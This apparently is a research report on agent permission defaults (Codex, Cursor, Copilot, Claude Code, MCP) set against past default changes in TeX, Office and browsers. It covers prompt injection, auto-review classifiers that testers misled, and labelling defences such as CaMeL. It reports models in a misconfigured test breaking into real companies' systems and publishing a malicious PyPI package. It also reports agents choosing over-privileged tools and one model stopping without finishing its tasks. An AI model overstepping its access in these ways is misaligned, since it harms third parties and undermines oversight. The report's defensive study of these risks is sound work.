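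Copilot's default level is called "Manual permissions", but common read-only commands run without a prompt. VS Code's sandbox is optional and still in preview on most systems. Without it, a command the user approves has the same access to files and the network as the user. Sessions in a worktree, a separate working copy of a project, always run at the "Allow all" level, with no prompts. Working in a copy may protect the original files from mistakes, but it doesn't stop a command from reading the rest of the disk or sending data out.

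### One command in Codex

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a calendar to a web page. Codex tries to run `npm install`, which downloads a package of ready-made code from the internet. Two settings determine what happens next.

Codex's sandbox mode sets what commands can access. Under the default, `workspace-write`, commands can write to the project folder and temporary folders but have no network access. The operating system enforces these limits. The approval policy sets when Codex has to stop and ask. Under the default, `on-request`, Codex can request permission to go beyond the sandbox.

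Codex therefore shows the developer an approval prompt for `npm install`. If the developer accepts, the command runs with the extra access and downloads the package. If the developer refuses, Codex has to build the calendar without the package.

Changing the approval policy to `never` removes the prompt but leaves the sandbox in place, so the download fails. If the developer turns on network access inside the sandbox, the download works without a prompt, but the command still cannot write outside the permitted folders. The command runs with neither the sandbox nor the prompt only when `danger-full-access` and `never` are set together. A developer can therefore stop the prompts without giving Codex access to the whole computer. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends `workspace-write` with `never` for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt.

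Users can also write rules for running commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI explains that a rule can allow, prompt for or forbid commands that begin with particular words. With a rule allowing `npm install`, the developer would not have to approve that command each time. However, packages can include scripts that run during installation, and those scripts would then also run outside the sandbox.

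In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that commands needing the network in VS Code's optional sandbox would automatically run again with broader network permissions, while the limits on files stayed in place. This is convenient for `npm install`, but unless VS Code asks the user before the second attempt, the network limit would do little to stop a hijacked agent.

#### Smaller limits inside the workspace

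Even in folders where Codex can write, the `.git` folder, which holds a project's version history, and the folders for Codex's own settings are read-only. Otherwise an agent could change a setting or plant a script that took effect later, outside the sandbox. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

Codex has a separate default for web searches, which use an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching pages live. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a prompt injection to the agent at short notice, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. The `--yolo` flag, which removes the sandbox, also makes searches use live pages by default, exposing the agent to more untrusted text.

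In August 2026, OpenAI removed `untrusted`, an optional Codex approval policy that was stricter than the default. Under it, Codex asked before running any command that might change something, even if the sandbox already limited that command. Vaughan dates the removal to version 0.149.0, released on 20 August. Security teams had used the policy as a second layer of protection. The default stayed the same, but users who wanted both layers lost a ready-made way to get them.

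OpenAI's staff use a different configuration from the one new users receive. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup that requires the sandbox, allows known internet destinations and asks about unfamiliar ones. The company also uses an automatic reviewer in place of the user.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents also use tools that other companies supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting them. A calendar company, for example, can write an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "find a free hour" and "delete a meeting". Any agent program that supports MCP can call those tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

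The protocol's specification is stricter about logins than about consent. In the November 2025 edition, authorisation is optional, but servers that use it must reject access tokens issued for other services and must not pass a user's token on to another service. These rules stop a server for one service from using a login meant for another.

That edition only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls. Its introduction states that applications must obtain the user's consent before calling any tool, but "must" is in lower case, and the specification makes such words binding only in capitals. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce consent. An application that runs every tool call without asking the user can therefore still exchange valid MCP messages.

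A calendar server receives the same request whether a user clicked Allow, a saved rule approved the call or nobody was present, so it can't tell whether the user approved the action. A login doesn't prove approval either, because an agent may hold a valid token without having the user's authority for a particular action, as Surapani and colleagues point out. For example, an agent asked to find a free hour may hold a token that also allows it to delete every meeting that week. The application has the user's request, so it can check the action against that request more easily than the server can. One fixed rule for all applications would also have to suit both weather forecasts and bank transfers.

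The applications have made different choices. Codex always asks before a tool call if the server labels the tool as destructive. But a malicious server could leave the label out, so the label is useful for catching accidents but not for stopping deliberate attacks. The specification requires applications to distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

VS Code lets users approve one tool or every tool from a server. It has separate settings for running a tool without approval and for adding its result to the conversation without review. Reviewing results matters because a harmless calendar lookup might return an entry written by a stranger that contains a prompt injection. Cursor sends MCP calls to its classifier unless they are on the user's allowlist.

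### VS Code stops running tasks automatically

A VS Code project can contain a file of tasks, which are commands for jobs such as building or testing the program. Some tasks can start when a developer opens the project folder. Before allowing this, a feature called Workspace Trust asks whether the developer trusts the folder's authors. If the developer answers no, VS Code opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits agents, the terminal, tasks and several other features, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*.

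On 20 January 2026, the security firm Jamf Threat Labs reported that attackers were sending developers malicious projects, often disguised as part of a job application. If the developer trusted the folder, VS Code ran the attackers' commands. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) recounts the argument that followed on the forum Hacker News.

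Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust was the protection and that users were bypassing it. He argued that blocking automatic tasks would not make a malicious folder safe to trust, since extensions and other features could still run code from it. Critics answered that people clicked through the warning without understanding it. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode did. Another thought the warning read like boilerplate because it said only that VS Code "may" run files automatically. Imms said "may" was accurate because VS Code cannot know what every extension will do.

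He still said that the team planned to change the default for tasks. VS Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), released on 4 February, turned automatic tasks off by default. The timing suggests that the attacks prompted the change, though the team may have planned it earlier. Users can restore the old behaviour with one setting, `task.allowAutomaticTasks`. Imms doubted that VS Code would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode, because this would confuse people and change the way they worked too much.

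The new default removes one immediate consequence of a mistaken click but, as Imms had warned, doesn't make the click safe. There seems to be no public count of the attacks it has stopped.

Meanwhile, VS Code let agents do more in trusted folders. Version 1.108 (December 2025) began automatically approving npm scripts listed in a project's own files if automatic approval for terminal commands was on. The stated reason was that using an agent already required Workspace Trust. Version 1.109 added more commands to the approved list. Someone who trusted a stranger's folder in February was better protected against tasks that started when the folder was opened, but an agent could run the stranger's npm scripts without another prompt.

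Cursor, which is built on VS Code's code, had a looser default in 2025. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* warned that Cursor came with Workspace Trust switched off, so a folder's tasks could run without asking the user. Cursor replied that users could turn Workspace Trust on and promised updated guidance. This protected only users who had read about the problem and changed the setting.

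### Cursor's default becomes Auto-review

Cursor also changed how its agent gets approval. Its earlier sandbox, described in Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, let commands read the disk and write to the workspace but blocked the network. The user had to approve any command that needed more access.

Even with these limits, some users expected prompts that they didn't get. *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a complaint from February 2026, reports that Cursor ran `git reset` and `git checkout`, which can discard recent work. Neither command was on the user's allowlist, but Cursor ran them because its sandbox allowed them. Codex would probably have asked first, since these commands change the `.git` folder, which Codex's sandbox keeps read-only, while Cursor protects only parts of that folder.

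Cursor then introduced Auto-review, a mode meant to ask the user for approval still less often. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives approval fatigue as the reason. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the allowlist run at once, other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and everything else goes to a classifier. The classifier can allow an action, tell the agent to try another way or ask the user. By 23 June 2026, Cursor's documentation described this mode as the default.

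Cursor drew another complaint for how it moved existing users to Auto-review. Its approval prompts included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". In *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that clicking Run to approve one command also changed the mode for all later ones, even for people who had deliberately chosen the allowlist. A Cursor employee agreed that this was not clear enough as consent and passed the complaint on. Users could untick the box, and Cursor would remember their choice. But someone with approval fatigue is unlikely to notice a ticked box, so the prompt was a poor place to ask for a lasting change.

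According to Cursor, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations in Auto-review include at least one interruption. These figures show that the mode rarely interrupts users, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it allows.

### Ways to ask less often

Cursor's solution combines several methods that Wang and colleagues examined in their May 2026 survey. They studied 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons, using information published by April. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions while the agent was working, and all the methods for reducing those prompts had drawbacks.

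| Method | How it reduces prompts | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | The tool remembers an approval for next time | Permissions build up, and users rarely remove them |
| Sandbox | Commands run unasked within fixed limits | Some tasks need wider access, and badly chosen limits give little protection |
| Plan approval | The user approves a plan instead of each step | The user no longer sees every command beforehand |
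| Session approval | One decision covers the whole session | Later actions get no separate decision |
| Full auto-run | The tool asks nothing | The user makes no decisions about individual actions |

Wang and colleagues considered risk-based screening the most promising method. It lets low-risk actions run and asks the user only about dangerous ones. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the amount of useful work completed by only 2%. Wang and colleagues found no product that used risk-based screening. They also found none that used labels to track which data an agent could trust, although eight papers had proposed such labels.

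The survey's conclusion about risk-based screening was already doubtful when it appeared. Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview in March, and OpenAI had added a similar reviewer to Codex in April. The survey's appendix describes Codex as approximating a risk-based method and lists Cursor among the systems that ask only above a certain level of risk. Perhaps the conclusion used a narrower definition, but the survey doesn't explain the difference.

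By November 2026, such screening was the default in Claude Code and Cursor and an option in Codex and Copilot. Copilot's "Assisted permissions" uses a model to judge each tool call and asks the user about any call the model doesn't approve. OpenClaw's `auto` mode sends commands outside its allowlist to an automatic reviewer before involving a person.

Wang and colleagues argued that people must stay involved because their requests are often ambiguous and an attacker who can fool an agent may also fool the model judging it. They cited the lack of fully automatic judges in products as evidence, but that evidence is weaker now that vendors let models approve many actions alone. Still, Copilot, Cursor and OpenClaw all refer difficult cases to the user, which is close to the combination of automatic filtering and human judgement that the survey recommends.

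#### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures based on the company's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and allowed 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

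Under the ordinary default, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. OpenAI had seen a sizable minority of its staff avoid such prompts by allowing every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with `--yolo`, much as a TeX document in 2009 could have started a second copy of TeX with full shell escape.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection attempts to run outside code, upload files or reveal secrets. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were actions not serious enough to block. That may be reasonable, but the score then depends partly on what OpenAI counts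 as harm.

They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so even a more accurate reviewer could miss harmful commands that run inside it. For example, Codex can delete a day's unsaved changes in the project folder without the command reaching the reviewer.

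## What the changes have in common and where they differ

The table below compares seven changes to default permissions, four in browsers and one each in TeX Live, Office and Claude Code. It leaves out Codex, Cursor and Copilot because their defaults have changed too recently to fill every column. Unless otherwise noted in a cell, "time taken" is measured from the first public test or announcement until most users had the new default.

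| Change | Starting default | Direction | Trigger | Who decided | Who objected | Remaining override | Time taken | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeX Live's restricted shell escape | No commands | Looser | Authors wanted automatic figure conversion | Volunteer maintainers | Developers who found holes in it | `-shell-escape`, or an option to forbid all commands | About a year, with one withdrawal | None |
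| Office's block on internet macros | One click ran them | Tighter | Criminals talked users into clicking | Microsoft | Macro developers and small firms | Unblock box, Trusted Locations, signatures, policies | 11 months, with one rollback | 93% fewer malicious macro emails in 2023 than in 2022, by IBM's count |
| Same-origin policy | Scripts could read other sites' windows | Tighter | Security holes and bad press | Netscape | Some web developers | `document.domain`, later CORS | About 7 months after the first test browser with JavaScript | None |
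| SameSite=Lax cookies | Sent with other sites' requests | Tighter | Forged requests | Google | Site owners and businesses that needed more time | SameSite=None; policies until 2025 | 15 months, with one rollback | None published |
| Third-party cookies | Allowed | Tighter, then abandoned | Tracking across sites | Google, under commitments to a regulator | Advertisers and publishers | None needed | Over 5 years until Google gave up | None, because the block never went beyond a test |
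| Local network access | Websites could contact home devices | Tighter | Attacks on routers | Google, then Mozilla | Developers and businesses | The user's permission; policies | About 5 years and two designs | Estimates of affected page loads, not of attacks |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Approval prompts | Depends on the user | Users approved nearly every prompt | Anthropic | Willison, who wanted a sandbox by default | Manual mode, bypass mode, rules | About 5 months, on the Pro, Max and Team plans | 89% of dangerous commands stopped, against 13.6% by people, in Anthropic's study |

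### Changing a default before people depend on it

The browser rows suggest that a default is easier to set before people depend on the access it removes. Within months, while few websites relied on reading one another's pages, Netscape blocked them from doing so. Google spent more than five years trying to phase out third-party cookies, which supported an advertising industry, and then gave up.

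Office fits this idea worst, because firms had relied on macros for more than 25 years by 2022, yet Microsoft finished its change in less time than Google needed for SameSite. Office probably differed from third-party cookies because a firm could exempt an important workbook and go on using it, much as sites could label their cookies under SameSite. Advertisers had no such way to keep third-party cookies permanently.

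How long people have depended on something therefore seems to matter less than how easily they can keep using it. Easy exceptions also create a risk, because an attacker may be able to use them or persuade a user to use them.

People may also depend on settings that differ from a program's official default. TeX Live had never run commands by default, but some Mac users had full shell escape anyway. Berry first thought that MacTeX had enabled it, but then said it was TeXShop, an editor for TeX documents, and perhaps other programs.

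### Who objects, and who notices the benefit

When a vendor tightens a default, the people whose work breaks notice at once. During Microsoft's rollback, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft says decision to unblock Office macros is temporary*, customers reported that they could not find the Unblock button. Someone whom the block had saved from opening a malicious invoice had nothing to report. A vendor that judges a change by customer feedback will therefore hear mostly about the problems it causes.

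TeX Live fits the pattern least well because its default became looser. Authors could easily see the benefit, since their figures now appeared in the PDF without a special option. The added risk fell on anyone who might compile a stranger's file, and most of them had no reason to think about it. No document stopped working, so the objections came from the few people who had looked for security holes.

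This suggests that a vendor that simply follows its users' complaints will tend to allow more over time, because users who notice a change dislike tightening and like loosening. Organised groups can partly correct for this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation spoke up for people at risk from macros and for people whom advertisers track, though Google still kept third-party cookies.

#### Three kinds of objection

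Objectors want different things, and a vendor that counts them all as "feedback" may respond to the wrong complaint.

Some people object because they lose a feature that worked. The administrators HKCERT describes thought unblocking downloaded documents several times a day would burden their users. Others think the risk is the user's own affair, as Preining did in 2009 when he compared trusting a stranger's TeX file to running a stranger's shell script. A third group thinks the new protection is too weak. Oberdiek wrote that the restricted setting "isn't much better" than the full one.

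More time or a suitable exception may satisfy the administrators, but an exception would only have confirmed Oberdiek's complaint. A stronger rule would have satisfied Oberdiek but broken more documents. Preining might have accepted either an exception or a stronger rule, as long as the developers did not have to anticipate every way users could hurt themselves.

The objections also call for different evidence. A vendor can count broken workbooks and test whether an allowed program starts others. Counting attacks can't settle whether adults should bear the risk of the files they open, because that is a question of values. But the answer depends partly on whether users know about the risk, which is why Cherepanov wanted a warning "in big letters".

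### Rollbacks that did not last

Developers withdrew four of the seven changes and later reintroduced them. TeX Live's restricted mode returned after a year, SameSite after three months and Office's macro block after a few weeks. Google's local network restriction also returned, but with a different design.

The developers had announced two of these returns in advance. In October 2009, Pégourié-Gonnard wrote that "when we re-introduce the feature", the team would try hard to stop a malicious program from posing as a permitted one. Microsoft said it was "fully committed" to its block in the update that No Longer Set reproduced. Such promises are weak evidence, though, because Google also kept setting new dates for removing third-party cookies. The cookie plan fits the pattern least well, since Google delayed it repeatedly and then dropped it.

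The work each change required probably mattered more than what the developers promised. TeX Live's maintainers had to repair code they controlled. As far as outsiders can tell, Microsoft mainly had to write better instructions. Google could resume its SameSite change once the worst of the pandemic's disruption had passed. For third-party cookies, it needed replacements that advertisers would accept and a regulator would approve, so others could delay the change indefinitely.

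Local network access shows a way out of such a position. Google stopped relying on the makers of old devices and asked users for permission instead. This let the change go ahead, but it added another prompt.

### Rules about where content came from

A rule based on where content came from usually leaves users with fewer decisions than a prompt does. Under the same-origin policy, the browser compares two addresses without showing users anything. Office's block works in much the same way for people who never need macros from the internet.

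It works less well when the rule blocks a legitimate file. The clerk with the supplier's price list used to click once and now has to unblock the file outside Office. Microsoft removed a decision for most people but gave those with a legitimate macro a longer task. The change may still be worthwhile, since the longer task is harder for an attacker to explain to a victim, but HKCERT's report suggests that some users with legitimate files also failed to complete it.

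Local network access fits the pattern least well. Chrome can identify the site making a request and can often detect that the request is going to a device in the home, but it still has to prompt the user, because the addresses don't show whether the site has a good reason to contact that printer. An origin rule can replace a prompt only where the origin is enough to decide whether to allow the request, as it nearly always is when an unrelated site tries to read someone's email.

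### Why people heed some warnings

If some decisions have to stay with users, it matters how often users make them with any care. Researchers have measured this on phones and in browsers, and their results differ widely.

*Android Permissions* reports a 2011 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop, where they asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones. They did not say beforehand that the study was about security.

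In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of the 24 people the researchers could assess looked at them. Ten didn't know the list existed. The other ten knew about it but didn't look, and three of them volunteered that they used to. Since about 90% of apps showed such a list, they may have tired of it.

Reading the list would not always have helped. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions about the meaning of permissions correctly. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as understood it correctly. Still, a fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions.

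The coffee-shop sample was small, so the true share of people who look could be from 5% to 37%. The survey's similar result makes a figure near 17% more believable, although respondents may have exaggerated how careful they are.

#### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, had a far larger sample and did not rely on self-reports. They recorded how Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data responded to 25,405,944 security warnings. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site.

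Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of warnings about phishing sites, which impersonate other sites to steal passwords. Chrome users clicked through 23.2% of malware warnings and 18.0% of phishing warnings. Both browsers also showed a warning when they could not confirm that a supposedly secure connection was safe. Firefox users clicked through 33.0% of these warnings and Chrome users 70.2%.

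So most people heeded five of the six warnings. One likely reason is that the list of malware and phishing sites was almost always right, while a connection warning often meant only that a site's owner had set something up badly. People who have seen many false alarms have some reason to expect another.

Repetition also seems to matter. Firefox could remember a user's exception for a site, whereas Chrome showed its connection warning on every visit. Within Chrome, users clicked through the most common connection error 81.8% of the time, and did so faster than for expired certificates, a rarer error they clicked through 57.4% of the time. This is consistent with fatigue, but Akhawe and Felt observed users rather than assigning them to different warnings. They calculated that up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates could have arisen because Chrome's figures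 left out visits to certain important sites, where it let nobody click through.

Technical skill did not seem to make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggested that skilled people may feel safer or be more willing to take risks, although using Linux is only a rough sign of skill.

#### A new design, tested at random

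A later experiment came closer to showing cause and effect. In 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, randomly gave users of Chrome's test versions one of four connection warnings, and recorded between 4,000 and 4,700 responses to each. They then compared how often people stayed away from the site:

| Warning | Share who stayed away |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
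| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text was shorter and avoided technical terms, but on its own it made almost no difference. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of users who stayed away rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the improvement.

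People behaved more safely without understanding much more. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the text of a warning and asked whether ignoring it might let a hacker read their email or give their computer malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose the correct answer, compared with 37.7% with the old text, but that is only about as many as would be right by tossing a coin.

Design can therefore steer people towards the safe choice, but only if the vendor knows which choice is safe. Chrome could recommend leaving the page because, if the recommendation was wrong, the user usually lost only one visit. Office could not as easily recommend refusing every macro, because many of its users needed macros for their jobs.

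The research is less clear about extra steps like those for Microsoft's Unblock box. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks to pass, stopped fewer people than Firefox's, which took one. The 2015 paper cites other results in which small hurdles made people 2% to 15% more likely to heed a warning. Leaving Office to change a file's properties is a bigger hurdle than another click, and neither study tested anything like it.

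### What a rule leaves open

Attackers and users both tend to move to whatever a rule still permits. After Microsoft announced its macro block, criminals turned to container and shortcut files. Proofpoint's researchers had first expected them to favour Excel's XLL add-ins, so even specialists can wrongly predict where attackers will go next. The new route can also have advantages for attackers. The security firm Sophos pointed out in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* (Wixey) that archives can make malicious content harder for security software like its own to inspect.

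Users look for ways around rules that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, by the summer of 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Most presumably wanted to get on with their work, but each such choice removes a check that might have stopped an attack.

TeX Live fits this worst, at least with respect to attackers. Its list included mpost, a drawing program that could start other programs, and this was a serious hole. In December 2016, Berry (2016), in *texmf.cnf/shell_escape_commands/!mpost*, asked the people who package TeX for other systems to remove it. He preferred not to explain why, but said the reason could be found online. Three months later, Bonaccorso (2017), in *TeX Live*, described the flaw on a public security mailing list. The wider flaw in LuaTeX apparently went unused for six years.

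The most likely explanation is that few criminals had ever made a living from TeX documents. The criminals who moved from Office macros to shortcut files already had victims, malware and a way to send email, so they needed only a new kind of attachment. A gap in a restriction is more dangerous when attackers already profit from the access it removes.

### How far seven cases can go

This report covers these seven changes because they are well known and have a long public record. People write more about changes that cause disputes than about changes that go smoothly, so the sample probably makes changes to defaults look more troubled than they usually are. It also leaves out vendors who considered a stricter default and rejected it.

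The cases aren't independent either. Google made three of the four browser changes within about six years, and its engineers could apply lessons from one to the next. The five generalisations also came from the same histories used to test them here, so it is unsurprising that they mostly fit.

Measurement is the weakest part of the evidence. Nobody seems to have counted attacks through TeX or between websites before those rules changed, and Proofpoint's figures for Office start too late to give a clear baseline. The best numbers for Claude Code come from the company that made the change, and the best for Office come from firms that sell security services.

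Among the published figures, only those from laboratory tests compare similar people with and without the new default over the same period. Microsoft could have made such a comparison. Its fastest general update channel received the macro block in July 2022 and its slowest in January 2023, so for more than five months some businesses had the block while others did not. Businesses that choose slow updates may differ in other ways, but counting macro infections in both groups before and after July would have given better evidence than any Office figure in the table's last column.

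## How far the lessons carry over to agent permissions

TeX Live, Office and web browsers mostly restrict instructions that somebody wrote before the user opened a file or page. An agent writes many of its own instructions while it works, as its user wants, often after reading text by strangers. Several lessons from the older cases are therefore weaker when applied to agents.

### An agent writes its own commands

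TeX Live's maintainers could examine the 13 programs on their allowlist one at a time. Reviewing an agent's allowlist this way is much less informative, because the agent can write the code that an allowed command runs. For example, an agent that may edit project files and run `npm test` can put any code in a test and run it.

Checking each action as it happens leaves gaps too. Tu and Tu (2026) note in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that an agent can sometimes edit a file to make a change that would have needed approval as a command. They cite outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode in which the classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped and did not examine 36.8% of actions at all. Anthropic's own figure for missed actions was 17%, on a different set of cases. Such rates depend heavily on which cases the testers choose,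 and the difference between these results is a reason to distrust any single figure.

For agents, Overleaf's container is therefore a better model than TeX Live's list of allowed commands, because it limits what a command can reach even if nobody has seen that command before.

### Labels that nothing enforces

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy themselves. An agent program can label a passage as coming from a web page, but the label is just more text for the model to read. Developers can train models to give some sources priority over others, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

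Surapani and colleagues recommend asking two separate questions about every tool call: whose authority the agent is using, and where the text that prompted the call came from. Both matter when an agent reads email, because the user has authorised it to read the inbox but strangers write most of the messages. If the agent follows instructions in a stranger's message, the stranger is using the user's authority. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

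### Harm without an attacker

Most of the older rules were meant to stop attackers, but agents can also do harm when nobody has tricked them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. Its models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

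Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the company shared the fictional target's name. In effect, it treated the lack of a barrier as permission. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

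These models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to carry out an attack, so Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the incidents weaken the conclusion from TeX that a gap does little harm while few criminals have a reason to look for it. An agent may find one because it is trying every way to finish its task.

The incidents also support Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude's explanations from auto mode's classifier. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

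### Users want agents to act

Microsoft could block macros from the internet without affecting most people, who never used them. But nearly everyone who starts a coding agent wants it to run commands, so a strict default interrupts almost all of them.

Some designs accept this trade-off. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., described in Willison 2025) proposes agents that resist attacks because they cannot take on arbitrary tasks. That may suit an agent that answers questions about customers' orders, but a developer usually wants a coding agent to deal with problems that nobody anticipated.

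### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, enforces rules based on source labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short plan for an agent asked to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a three-line program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
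2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the messages with a label recording where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which cannot use tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from untrusted messages.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and either allows or refuses the call.

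If a stranger posts "forward all files to me" in the channel, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no line that forwards files. But the stranger could post a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned and send the message to the wrong person, unless a policy forbade sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources. That policy would also block Bob's real address, because it comes from the same channel.

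#### What it costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured this drawback on 16 banking tasks, each attempted three times. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels. A plan in Randori can use an explicit override called "endorse" to mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable, and a reviewer can see where it did so.

| Completed runs, out of 48 | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
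|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without security policies | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL with security policies | 18 | 18 |
| Randori without its override | Not reported | 26 |
| Randori with its override | 36 | 31 |

CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed runs. With MiMo-v2.5, attacks succeeded in 4 of 382 runs without policies and in none of 357 with them. Most of the protection came from writing the plan first, since about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the plan would not normally contain. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks. Still, an office worker would probably notice the uncompleted tasks long before noticing that attacks had been prevented.

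Randori's override recovered some of the lost tasks while weakening security only slightly. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and labels cannot help much when the user has told the agent to trust the source.

CaMeL may reduce task success less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it without policies on 112 industrial tasks that several agents worked on together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In a separate test of 949 attack cases per model, none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this does not prove the model is immune, because other testers have found attacks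 that work against every leading model they tried.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a source label can disappear when one agent passes work to another. The first agent treats a stranger's text as data, but the second receives it as part of its instructions. They fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, which lowered the attack success rate by another 3.2 points on average. Windows had a similar problem when a spreadsheet inside a disc image lost its Mark of the Web.

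Debugging is harder to fit into this design. An agent fixing a failing test has to read the error message before deciding what to do, and a stranger may have written that message. A complete plan made beforehand would have to anticipate every possible cause.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

Even when every available tool is permitted, an agent can choose one with far more access than the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had limited access, and the other three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. The limited tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

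The researchers counted how often a model used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had a limited one left to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Models were more likely to choose overly powerful tools after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce this behavior. It made one Qwen model much safer on a standard test of harmful requests, but raised its use of overly powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

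In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the tasks on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of access. For example, a tool that changed an employee's manager through the normal personnel system might be labelled "write, cost 3/10", and one that edited the database directly "administer, cost 8/10".

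The labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 points. But on most models, the agent tried each limited tool once and then moved to a powerful one, even though retrying a limited tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

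Caution had a drawback here too. With no labels or special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped after each limited tool had failed once.

A refusal from a permission system is also a failure, so it might lead an agent to try a more powerful tool. Neither experiment tested this, since the errors in both were temporary faults. Including a permitted alternative in the refusal would be a sensible precaution.

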